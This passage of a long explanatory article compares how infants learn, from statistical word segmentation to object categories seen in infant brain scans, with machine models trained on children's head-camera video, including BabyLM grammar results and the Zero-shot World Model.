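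Each infant then heard three-syllable strings one at a time, each repeating for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. Infants often attend longer to something new. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in an unfamiliar order. The second experiment, with another 24 infants, used "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. The infants had heard these sequences in the stream too, but they listened longer to part-words (7.60 seconds) than to words (6.77 seconds). Both differences are small but statistically significant.

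The second result has another possible explanation. Each word came up about 45 times and each part-word only about 15, so the infants might simply have noticed which sequences were more common. A 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, used some words more often than others so that the words and part-words in the test had occurred equally often, and the infants still told them apart.

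In a commentary published with the original report, Bates and Elman wrote that the team had proven "that babies can learn". The remark challenged the many theorists who believed that children acquire language too quickly, and from too little evidence, for learning to play the main role.

The ability is not specific to language. Aslin lists experiments in which people learned similar patterns in musical tones, shapes and touches, and one in which rats learned them from speech. Aslin and Newport (2012) describe two-month-olds who could distinguish a familiar sequence of shapes from a new one.

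Infants also generalise beyond the examples they hear. In an experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, infants listened to sequences such as "le di di" and "wi je je", in which the second syllable repeats. They later distinguished this pattern from a different one, even when every syllable was new. LouAnn Gerken then showed that how broadly infants generalise depends on the examples. If all the examples also end in the same syllable, they fit both a rule about repetition and a narrower one about that syllable, and infants tend to generalise more narrowly. The sounds alone don't determine which rule is right, so the infants must have an inductive bias.

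### How perception narrows in the first year

Exposure can also make infants worse at some distinctions. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported that most infants from English-speaking homes could hear the difference between certain Hindi consonants at six to eight months, but few could at ten to twelve months. In 2002 Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found a similar change with faces. Six-month-olds could tell individual monkeys apart as well as individual people, while nine-month-olds and adults could tell only people apart.

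One explanation is that infants learn how sounds are distributed in the speech around them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Statistical Learning* cites a 2002 study in which Jessica Maye, Janet Werker and LouAnn Gerken played infants syllables that ranged from one consonant to a similar one. One group mostly heard syllables from near the two ends of the range, and the other mostly heard syllables from the middle. Only the first group later distinguished the two ends. The infants seem to have used the distribution to decide whether there were two categories or one, whereas k-means needs a person to choose the number of groups.

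Adults still depend on experience in this way. Hernandez-Garcia gives the example of upside-down faces, which people recognise poorly, probably because they rarely see them. Skill learned from exposure doesn't always carry over to things that look only slightly different.

### Object categories at two months

Looking times show what infants can tell apart, but not how their brains represent it. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed awake infants pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping carts, with three pictures per category. They measured the infants' brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They obtained usable scans from 101 infants at about two months and 44 at about nine months, and compared these with scans from 17 adults.

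The team measured how similar the brain activity patterns were for every pair of pictures. If the brain groups objects by category, two different cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a tree. This was already true at two months in the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps adults recognise objects. The result held after the team allowed for differences in size, colour and two measures of shape.

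The brain patterns also reflected, though only weakly at two months, the division between animate things, such as cats, and inanimate ones, which here included trees. The correlation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. In earlier studies of looking behaviour, infants showed no sign of this division until about ten months. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, another imaging study, reports that even the ability to look differently at faces and objects emerges between four and ten months.

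The categories appeared later in some parts of the brain than in others. An area on the side of the brain that responds strongly to objects in adults showed no categories at either two or nine months. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, study co-author Rhodri Cusack suggests that this area may need connections to movement, which develop as babies learn to reach and grasp.

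O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants' brain patterns with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. A trained network matched them better than an untrained one, whether it had learned with or without labels. Features that a machine can learn from unlabelled pictures are therefore similar to those in a two-month-old's brain. But the match doesn't show that the infants had learned them, because evolution could have produced similar features. The team leaves the question open, and notes that two-month-olds have blurry sight and limited colour vision, which makes it less likely that they learned everything from experience.

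The team's data could help settle whether visual experience drives the categories. Of the 130 two-month-olds who took part, 29 were born prematurely, and the team counted age from the due date. A baby born two months early and scanned at a corrected age of two months has had about four months of visual experience. If experience drives the categories, they should be clearer in such babies than in full-term babies of the same corrected age, though premature birth can affect the brain in other ways. The team plans to compare the two groups.

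### Choosing what to look at

In these experiments, researchers mostly chose what the infants saw or heard. At home, infants influence this themselves by turning their heads, picking things up and losing interest. Aslin cites a study in which infants tended to stop attending to sequences that were too simple or too complex to teach them anything. Yang and colleagues had to find a similar balance when they chose how much of each picture to hide from their image network.

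Word learning shows why such choices might matter. A child who hears a new word has to connect it to the right object among many (Zhang and Yu, 2025, *Selective attention in early word learning*). Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies this problem by having parents and children wear eye trackers with outward-facing cameras while they go about ordinary activities in a laboratory built like an apartment. When he first tried the cameras on his own children, he found that they often couldn't see what he was pointing at (Oppenheimer, 2026, *Baby Geniuses*).

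In a recent study, Yu's team recorded parents and toddlers reading a picture book together. The children's pointing did more than their parents' to focus attention and narrow down what a word might mean. *Leader–follower dynamics during early social interactions matter for infant word learning* examined a related effect in 14-month-olds playing with unfamiliar objects. The infants' brain activity showed stronger signs of attention when they looked at an object on their own initiative. The researchers had predicted that naming an object at such moments would help infants learn the word.

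These studies don't prove that choosing improves learning, since children may point at things they already find interesting or partly know. *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of choice more directly. Some infants aged 20 to 23 months could control what appeared on a screen by looking at it, while others could not. The infants with control learned new words no better than those without it. Control over a screen may be too limited to matter, or the benefit at home may come from parents who respond to what the child is doing.

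Even if choosing what to look at helps children learn, it is not supervision in the usual sense. A toddler who holds a cup close to her face sees it better but doesn't learn what it is called. She is selecting her own training data, which engineers do for most machine learning systems.

### Eyes, names and consequences

Other people also influence which speech infants learn from. The University of Cambridge's *Eye contact helps infants tune in to speakers brainwaves and learn language* describes a study, published in July 2026, of 42 infants aged eight to ten months in Britain and Singapore. The infants watched videos of a woman speaking three nonsense languages, each made of repeated three-syllable sequences. She wore clear glasses for one language, partly shaded ones for another and dark ones for the third. The infants looked at the screen for about the same time with each language, but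 learned only the one she spoke while they could clearly see her eyes.

The researchers had recorded the speaker's brainwaves during filming. The infants' brainwaves followed hers more closely when her eyes were visible, and this closer match predicted learning better than the infants' own brain activity did. Whether the match causes the learning is less clear. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) cites a 2020 review that considered whether such synchrony might be only a by-product of two people following the same event.

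The infants still had to work out from the syllables where one word ended and the next began, because the speaker's eyes did not show this. Eye contact can't always be necessary, because Saffran's infants learned from a synthesised voice with no face. It may matter most when infants have several sources to choose between, as they did here.

A live person's presence also seems to matter for learning speech sounds. Dolan describes a 2003 study in which nine-month-olds learned foreign sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings of the same lessons. A live person can respond to the infant, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of eye contact.

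Naming comes much closer to ordinary supervision. When a parent points at an animal and says "giraffe", the child gets a label. Hernandez-Garcia uses such cases to dispute the common claim that children learn to recognise objects with little or no supervision. Names can also affect perception. In 2009 Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson reported on infants who, between the ages of six and nine months, looked at a picture book of monkeys with their parents. At nine months, infants who had heard a different name for each monkey could still tell monkeys apart, but those who had heard "monkey" every time, or no name, could not.

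Actions give a different kind of feedback. If a child drops a cup, she learns that her grip was wrong but not which grip would have worked, so the feedback is closer to a reward in reinforcement learning than to a label. She can also predict what the cup will look like as it falls and compare that with what she sees, which is self-supervised learning. negrinho's blog post *The illusion of unsupervised learning* counts pleasure and pain as supervision too, since evolution made them rough guides to survival. They may teach a child to avoid a hot stove, but they can't explain how Saffran's infants learned which syllables belonged together.

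So childhood as a whole involves a lot of supervision, but parents label only a small part of what a child sees. Their labels also can't explain the categories in a two-month-old's brain, because a baby that young doesn't yet know what the words mean.

### Core knowledge or general learning

Infants might also need little teaching because they are born knowing something. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that they have a few inborn systems, which she calls core knowledge, for understanding such things as objects, people's actions, numbers and places. The system for objects, for example, represents them as solid things that hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another only on contact. Elizabeth Bates and Jeffrey Elman argued instead that general learning can extract most such knowledge from experience, though they accepted that the brain's structure and the timing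 of its development are partly inborn.

If knowledge of objects is inborn, infants should show it before they have had the relevant experience, and they should still have it if they grow up without that experience. If infants learn it, it should develop with experience and change when the experience changes.

The first prediction is hard to test because very young infants see poorly. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. When the block was gone, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they expected a single rod. Newborns in a later study looked longer at the single rod, which suggested that this expectation is learned. But when another team made the rod jump between positions, which newborns may see more easily than smooth motion, newborns also looked longer at the two short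 rods. Those in the earlier study may therefore have failed because of weak vision, not a lack of knowledge.

Researchers have raised monkeys without letting them see faces, which would be unethical to do with children. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys kept from seeing any face for at least six months still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects, and could tell individual faces apart. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they became better at telling apart faces of that kind than of the other. These results suggest that monkeys are born with a general ability to process faces, which experience narrows. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without faces did not develop the usual face-selective brain areas and did not look preferentially at faces. The two studies disagree about whether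 the preference for faces is inborn, but both found that experience had a strong effect.

*Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (Deen, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) found in brain scans that, by four to six months, the areas responding to faces and scenes were arranged much as in adults but were less specialised. That arrangement could be inborn or the result of several months of looking. Machines can show what is learnable. V-JEPA, for example, learned from video alone that hidden objects continue to exist, so finding the same knowledge in a four-month-old doesn't prove that it is inborn.

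A compromise is that infants inherit ways of learning more than they inherit facts. Saffran, Aslin and Newport suggested this in 1996, and later work fits it reasonably well. For example, Aslin notes that people learn links between adjacent sounds more easily than links between sounds farther apart. Six-month-olds also don't group two syllables together when a phrase boundary separates them. Such limits help learners because speech contains far too many possible patterns to track.

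### What a genome can pass on

Hernandez-Garcia compares evolution to pretraining, with natural selection as the supervisory signal. On this view, comparing a newborn to a network with random parameters is misleading, because the newborn's brain already reflects millions of years of selection. Training a network from scratch may be more like evolution than like one child's learning.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that a genome is too small to pass on a finished brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would take

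100 trillion × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if every base pair described the brain. Some animals' genomes could hold a full list of their neural connections. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take roughly 63,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

Zador argued that much animal behaviour is inborn, and that genomes must encode it as compact rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its nearest neighbours" is short but can determine billions of connections. In terms of the compression theory, the genome can specify only brains that have a short description. This rules out inheriting thousands of detailed concepts, each with its own wiring, but it may allow a few general principles about objects. No one knows how many bits it would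 take to wire a brain to expect hidden objects to persist, so we can't use the calculation to decide between Spelke and her critics.

Evolution is also supervision only in a loose sense. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, which is closer to choosing the best of many network designs by their overall scores than to supplying the right answer for each situation an animal meets. A child therefore inherits mainly an inductive bias, and possibly some knowledge of things that stayed the same for millions of years. Saffran's experiment used invented words, so the infants must have learned them in those two minutes.

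## Training machines on what a child sees and hears

The infants in Saffran's study picked out four invented words after two minutes of speech, while a language model trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Children might get more data than this comparison suggests, or they might learn more from each hour of it. Researchers can now at least partly separate these explanations by training machines on video from cameras that children wore on their heads.

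### How much data a child gets

LeCun argues that a young child takes in as much data as a language model. In *World Models*, he puts the waking hours of a child's first four years at 16,000. He assumes that the 2 million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about 1 byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun rounds this down to 1.1 × 10¹⁴. A typical language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in slightly more data than the model's training text contains. Reading that text would take a person 400,000 years at nine hours a day.

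But much of what a child sees repeats what she saw a moment earlier. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in ordinary web videos. They gave a network one frame and had it predict another from a fraction of a second later. Also revealing 1% of the later frame cut the error on its hidden parts by 65%, and revealing 10% cut it by 90%. If signals in the optic nerve were equally repetitive, a child might get only about a tenth as much new information as LeCun's figure implies. That is a very rough guess, because prediction error doesn't measure bytes and the retina removes some repetition before the signal reaches the nerve. Text is also redundant, though less so than video.

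Children get far less language than machines do, however. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. LeCun's language model gets 20 trillion words, 400,000 times as many. A child's visual experience could explain how she learns about objects and space, but it can't explain how she learns grammar from so few words unless sight helps a great deal with language.

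Sutskever thinks people probably have a better way of learning than models do, and not just more inborn knowledge. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was fairly sure that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. He accepted that evolution might explain this, because animals have needed good vision for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from far less practice than models need.

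The argument is plausible but not decisive. A student who takes up programming already has many years of seeing, talking and schooling to build on. Sutskever also acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, so people may have more computing power as well as a better method. And although models now do research mathematics, they do so after enormous amounts of training, so this doesn't show how much they can learn from a little.

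### Cameras on children's heads

Training a machine on a child's own experience removes some of the difference between the data that machines and children learn from. The best-known early collection is *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021), for which three infants wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* lists 221, 141 and 137 hours of video from the three children, including meals, play, reading and trips outdoors. The recordings cover only a few percent of the children's waking time, and they are not typical, because each child had a psychologist as a primary caregiver.

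BabyView is larger than SAYCam and has sharper pictures. Its 2025 release contains 868 hours of video, mostly from 34 children between about five months and three years old, with some recordings of older children in a preschool. At ten waking hours a day, that is less than three months of experience. Both datasets record sight and sound but not touch.

This kind of video is hard to learn from because the camera shakes, hands block the view and the same few rooms keep appearing, but machines can still learn something from it. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, compared networks trained on 194 hours of SAYCam video from one child. With a readout trained on labels, DINO put about 73% of pictures into the right one of 26 classes, while guessing would get about 4%. Networks trained to fill in hidden patches of video scored between 45% and 59%.

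Those test pictures came from the same child's recordings, so they don't show how well the features transfer. On separate videos of toys in 12 categories, DINO scored up to 81%, and none of the patch-filling networks exceeded 42%. One child's view is evidently enough to learn features useful for recognising objects, at least when labels are available for the readout, but the result depends heavily on the training method.

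### Linking words to what the child sees

Children also have to learn what objects are called. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child. They used contrastive learning to match each frame with the words someone was saying at the time, and the network learned to connect some words with the right objects. This was important because nobody had labelled the objects for training. The study did not establish how reliable such learning is or how far it extends.

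Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, tested the idea on the larger BabyView collection and got much weaker results. They first measured how well speech matches what is in view. If a parent asks "Are you hungry?" while the child is looking at a shoe, the sentence doesn't help her learn the word "shoe". They used an existing model to rate how well each sentence fitted its picture, then compared these ratings with those for randomly shuffled pairs. The score is 0 if real pairs fit no better than shuffled ones and 1 if the two sets of ratings don't overlap. Captions written for photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.01. A different rating model gave 0.97, 0.42 and 0.06.

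The team then trained two kinds of model, CLIP+ and LLaVA, on similar amounts of each type of data. CLIP+ learns to match pictures with sentences, and LLaVA learns to generate the sentence from the picture. About 3,700 test questions, on which guessing would score 50%, covered nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, using words from each model's own training data.

| Training data | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
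|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Existing models trained on data from across the web scored between 79% and 93%.

To check whether matching was the cause, the team gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. CLIP+ scored 64.6% with half the captions wrong and 61.2% with three-quarters wrong, but fell to chance when all were wrong, so matching clearly matters. But the model with three-quarters of its captions wrong still did much better than one trained on BabyView. The child's data must therefore either match even less often or be harder to use for other reasons, such as less clear pictures and utterances that average only five words.

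Training on speech and video together didn't improve how well the models handled language. On tests of grammar and word meaning without pictures, the score for CLIP+'s text network fell from 72.4% to 71.4%, and the score for LLaVA's fell from 58.8% to 54.6%.

Children do learn words from this kind of experience, so the models must lack something. Lin and colleagues suggest several abilities they may be missing, including following a speaker's gaze or pointing, connecting speech with things that were in view a little earlier, and learning from handling objects. The experiments on pointing and eye contact in infants fit this explanation. But nobody will know which of these abilities matters most until a model that uses them does better on the same recordings.

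### Impossible events

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained V-JEPA on BabyView and tested it on pairs of possible and impossible videos, as Garrido and colleagues had done with models trained on web video. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. By the end of training, the model's accuracy was still close to 50% on the Physical Concepts test and had risen from about 50% to the mid-50s on IntPhys. The V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues tested had scored 98% on IntPhys.

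The child's-eye video may not be the main reason for this gap. Xu and Cai's network was small and trained for the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of viewing. Garrido and colleagues trained their model on 128 hours of video, repeated for the equivalent of 30 years, roughly 175 times as long. A larger network with much longer training might learn more from BabyView.

Xu and Cai also found a problem with the test. Researchers normally average the prediction error over the whole picture, so an irrelevant difference in the background can decide the result. Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event became visible, and measured the error only there. At an early stage of BabyView training, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs.

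On the principle that objects move along continuous paths, a V-JEPA trained on SAYCam scored about 80% with the whole-picture method but only 54% at the place where the violation occurred. A larger model trained on two million web videos scored 68% with the whole-picture method and 73% at the violation. Whole-picture scores can therefore make a model's grasp of physics look better or worse than it is. This also applies to the earlier V-JEPA results, although Garrido and colleagues' comparisons with untrained networks make it unlikely that background differences explain all of them.

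### Grammar from a child's share of words

In language, the main test is BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023. Teams train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A child hears 50 million by the age of five. The rules now allow ten passes through the text, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they don't limit computing power. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces the fourth competition, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

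The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In September 2026 Bazin and colleagues reviewed the results of the first three competitions and related studies. The best model, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers are right 96% of the time.

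Models fall much further short on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who followed word order instead of sentence structure would move the first "is" and get "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" On a test of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on up to five times as much text didn't help.

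The best BLiMP scores also come from models trained on data unlike a child's experience. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first competition's datasets was developmentally plausible. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trained on a mixture that included educational web pages and machine-written text. Only about 10% of the mixture was speech to children. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no speech to children. Models also receive text with the words already separated, while infants have to find the words in a stream of sound.

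The evidence is mixed on whether speech to children is especially good training material. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that language models and children learn differently. That is likely, but the result could also mean that both kinds of text contain enough of the basic grammar that BLiMP tests.

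The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have inborn knowledge of grammar because the speech they hear is consistent with too many possible rules. Some researchers say language models disprove this. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models with excellent grammar were trained on far more words than any child encounters, and that models trained on only as many words as a child encounters still fall short. These failures don't show that Chomsky was right either, since a better learning method might succeed.

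### How the Zero-shot World Model learns

The strongest result so far from children's video comes from Aw and colleagues' Zero-shot World Model (ZWM). It learns by predicting pixels, and it estimates motion, depth and object outlines without a readout trained on labels. "Zero-shot" means that nobody gives it examples of these tasks.

Each training example is a pair of frames from the same video, 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart, with each frame divided into 1,024 square patches. The network receives all of the first frame but only a random 10% of the patches from the second, and must predict the rest. The loss is the average squared error on the hidden pixels.

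The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few patches from the second show how things have moved. If a cup is in the middle of the first frame and a revealed patch shows part of its rim farther to the right, the network can lower its loss by predicting that the whole cup has moved right. To predict well across millions of pairs of frames, it has to learn which pixels usually move together.

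Engineers can then use the trained network to answer questions by changing its input slightly and comparing the two predictions. Take a single row of eight pixels. The first frame is

0 0 4 5 0 0 0 0

and the only revealed pixel of the second frame is a 5 in sixth place. A well-trained network would predict that the object has moved two places to the right:

0 0 0 0 4 5 0 0

Now raise the 4 in the first frame to 5 and run the network again with the same revealed pixel. The new prediction is

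0 0 0 0 5 5 0 0

The two predictions differ only in the fifth position, so the pixel that was third in the first frame must have moved there. This measures the pixel's motion without any labelled examples. In the real system, the software adds a small white dot to the first frame and finds where the prediction changes most.

The same method works for depth, using pictures from two cameras side by side, like a pair of eyes. A point's shift from one picture to the other is inversely proportional to its distance. If a point 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels, one 10 metres away shifts by 10. Of any two points, the one that shifts more is therefore nearer.

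To find an object, the software takes one patch of a still picture and places it 25 to 35 pixels away in the second frame. It keeps the corners of the picture in place to indicate that the camera has not moved. The network predicts the rest of the frame, and usually moves the whole object along with the patch. The software measures which pixels moved, repeats the process in eight directions, and combines the results into an outline.

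The network can also predict what happens when a hand moves something. The software reveals the hand's new position, and the network predicts the rest of the scene. The prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first.

### Results from 34 children and from one

Aw and colleagues trained BabyZWM, a billion-parameter version, on the 868 hours of BabyView. They also trained the same design on about 7,000 hours of varied video. The table compares these models with a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView and, for each test, the best specialist system that learned from labels.

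| Test | BabyZWM | Same design, varied video | Best specialist | V-JEPA 2 on BabyView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: points tracked correctly between two frames | 65.0% | 74.0% | 62.5% | 21.5% |
| Depth: choosing the farther of two points | 89.3% | 96.1% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Objects: overlap with the true outline | 50.0% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 37.3% |
| Physics: effects of a moving hand | 95% | 100% | – | 37% |

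The motion result is the most impressive, because the specialist systems learned from examples with known motion. One of them, CoTracker3, scores 74.5% and beats BabyZWM when it can use the whole video, but ZWM can use only two frames. The depth test has only about 100 pairs of points, so chance may explain why the larger BabyZWM scored lower than the version with 170 million parameters, which scored 94.2%. BabyView's cameras have only one lens, so the network had to apply what it had learned from motion over time to pictures taken from two positions at once.

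The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is harder to interpret because Aw and colleagues had no direct way to get motion or outlines from it, so they matched patches with similar features. The same V-JEPA 2 reached 53% on ImageNet with a readout trained on labels, so it had learned a good deal that these tests don't measure. A DINOv3 model trained on BabyView scored 48.4% on object outlines, almost the same as BabyZWM, and 51.9% with larger pictures. ZWM's advantage is clearest for motion and depth.

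Aw and colleagues also trained a model on 132 hours of recordings from one child, made when the child was 9 to 30 months old. That is about two weeks of waking experience, most of it in familiar places. On most tests, the model did about as well as the one trained on all 34 children. Variety between homes therefore seems to matter little for these skills.

In another experiment, the network went through this child's recordings only once, in order of age. Ordinary training shuffles the data, partly because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The team shuffled clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day, and the results were again similar. This is encouraging for continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience without losing earlier knowledge, but it is a fairly easy case because motion and depth follow the same rules when a child is 9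 months old as at 30 months. A harder test would require the model to keep rare knowledge that later recordings don't refresh.

The model learned the skills at different speeds. It made 80% of its eventual progress on depth within the first 5% of its training, but needed about 70% of its training to make the same share of progress on object outlines. Aw and colleagues warn against comparing this order with children's development, because the tests differ in difficulty.

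They also used the network's features to predict brain activity in people and monkeys looking at pictures. For the higher visual areas, training on BabyView instead of the usual video made V-JEPA 2's predictions 10.4% worse but ZWM's only about 2% worse. All the models matched the brain's general sequence of visual areas, so that match is not evidence for ZWM in particular.

### Which parts of the method matter

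ZWM differs from earlier systems in how engineers train it and get answers from it. Aw and colleagues tested both differences using the 170-million-parameter version. In the table, "compare predictions" is ZWM's own method of getting answers, and "match features" is the method they used for V-JEPA 2.

| Visible during training | How engineers get the answer | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
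| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Compare predictions | 61.6% | 94.2% | 49.6% |
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Match features | 52.6% | 87.2% | 41.7% |
| 10% of each frame | Compare predictions | 54.2% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| 10% of each frame | Match features | 34.4% | 69.5% | 37.9% |
| 55% of each frame | Compare predictions | 48.2% | 73.8% | 21.3% |
| 55% of each frame | Match features | 12.7% | 54.3% | 16.3% |

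The version with 55% of each frame is the most informative comparison because it gives the network as many patches in total as standard ZWM does. Spreading them evenly over both frames lowers the score for object outlines from 49.6% to 21.3%. With so much of both frames visible, the network can fill many gaps from nearby patches, and no small set of patches controls the motion, so moving one patch has little effect on the rest of the prediction.

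The model therefore learns how things move from its training, and comparing predictions uses more of what it learned than matching features does. This suggests that some earlier models trained on children's video had learned more than their test scores showed.

### What the model leaves out

ZWM can outline a cup but can't label it as a cup. Its training includes no speech, and Aw and colleagues leave the learning of named categories to future work.

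The model also has no memory beyond two frames. It can't keep track of a ball that rolls behind a screen, so the team didn't test whether it predicts that hidden objects still exist. The team's physics test was new and covered only 100 pairs of frames, of events such as a hand pushing one object into another. V-JEPA 2 trained on web video also did very well on it, so the test can't distinguish between good models. In a separate trial with 12 scenes, ZWM seemed to predict that heavy objects would push light ones aside but not the reverse. The team regards this result as preliminary.

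Because ZWM makes a single prediction and trains on squared error, its predicted images blur when several outcomes are possible. The revealed patches are usually enough to determine what happened over a fraction of a second, but they would not be over several seconds, so the current design is unsuited to planning far ahead.

The readouts need no labels, but people designed them. For each task, a researcher decided what to change in the picture, what to compare and how to turn the difference into an answer. In the physics test, people also marked the position of the hand. Aw and colleagues compare these procedures to instructions without examples, and suggest that evolution could have built similar procedures into the brain, since they are short enough for a genome to encode. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a good score on a vision test is not evidence that infants' brains work this way.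 The team also did not give children the same tests, so it can't say how close the model comes to a child of any particular age.

Even so, ZWM closes much of the gap in data for one part of early vision. It learned to judge motion and depth, find the edges of objects and predict simple contact from no more video than a young child sees, without labels or carefully chosen pictures. It scored between 5 and 11 percentage points lower on the four main tests when trained on children's video than when trained on 7,000 hours of varied video. The gap in language remains much wider. ZWM can find the cup in a BabyView recording, but models trained to learn the word "cup" from the same recordings did little better than guessing.

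## The learning decisions that engineers still make

The Zero-shot World Model learned from ordinary recordings of children's lives, but engineers decided how it would learn. They chose to have it predict one frame from another, and they set how far apart the frames should be and how much of the second frame to hide. Nobody makes such choices for a child. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current systems do not learn by themselves, because the people who build them do so much of the work.

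### Who supplies the data and the task

Dupoux and colleagues describe self-supervised learning in terms of two things that come from outside the model. One is D, the distribution that the data come from. The other is G, a task generator, which turns each item x into an input and a target:

(x_input, x_target) = G(x)

Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over items from D:

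average of L(f_θ(x_input), x_target)

Here f_θ is the model. In the hidden-patch example, D is a hospital's archive of mammograms and G is the program that hides the patches. Gradient descent changes only θ, so it can't add images to D or make G hide larger areas when the task becomes too easy.

Engineers also decide the order of the training stages and when to stop. Language models learn to predict text before they learn to follow instructions because engineers found by trial and error that this order works. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed until engineers train it again.

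### A blueprint with three parts

Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that would make these decisions itself. It would combine System A, which learns by observing, as self-supervised models do, with System B, which learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. System B needs a huge number of attempts to learn even simple tasks, but System A can reduce that number by predicting what an action will do. System A can't get better data on its own, so System B can collect it by moving the camera or picking something up.

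System M switches between the two. It processes only a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, rather than pictures or movements, and uses them to open and close connections between the other parts. Suppose a household robot can't open a jar. At first System M might let System B try different grips while System A learns from the results. If the attempts kept failing, System M could point the camera at a person opening a jar and let System A learn from that. Later it could disconnect the sensors and motors and train both systems on stored memories, much as animals' brains replay experiences during sleep.

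System M's rules would stay fixed during the machine's lifetime. An outer search, modelled on evolution, would find those rules and the starting parameters of Systems A and B. Each simulated agent would learn over its lifetime, a fitness function would score the result, and the search would use the scores to adjust the starting state for the next generation.

The authors acknowledge that their proposal is a blueprint. They expect the search to need millions of simulated lives. A million five-year childhoods add up to 5 million years of experience, which would take five years to simulate on 1,000 machines that each ran 1,000 times faster than real time. In March 2026, they thought fully autonomous learning was probably decades away.

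Some parts of a system that could make its own learning decisions already exist, but engineers still decide how to combine them. Programs such as MuZero and Dreamer combine a learned world model with planning, and have beaten people at games. Prioritised experience replay trains a system more often on the past experiences it predicted worst. Some language models can switch between a quick answer and a longer search.

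Even with the complete design, people would still have to choose the fitness function and the simulated environments. That is far fewer decisions than engineers make now, but everything the agent learned would depend on those two.

### What curation does to a self-supervised model

Of these decisions, the choice of data has the effect that is easiest to measure. Large collections of web images contain many pictures of a few popular subjects, and self-supervised methods developed on curated datasets often do worse when trained on them. *Divide and Contrast* (2021) reported drops of up to 9% when such methods were trained on uncurated images.

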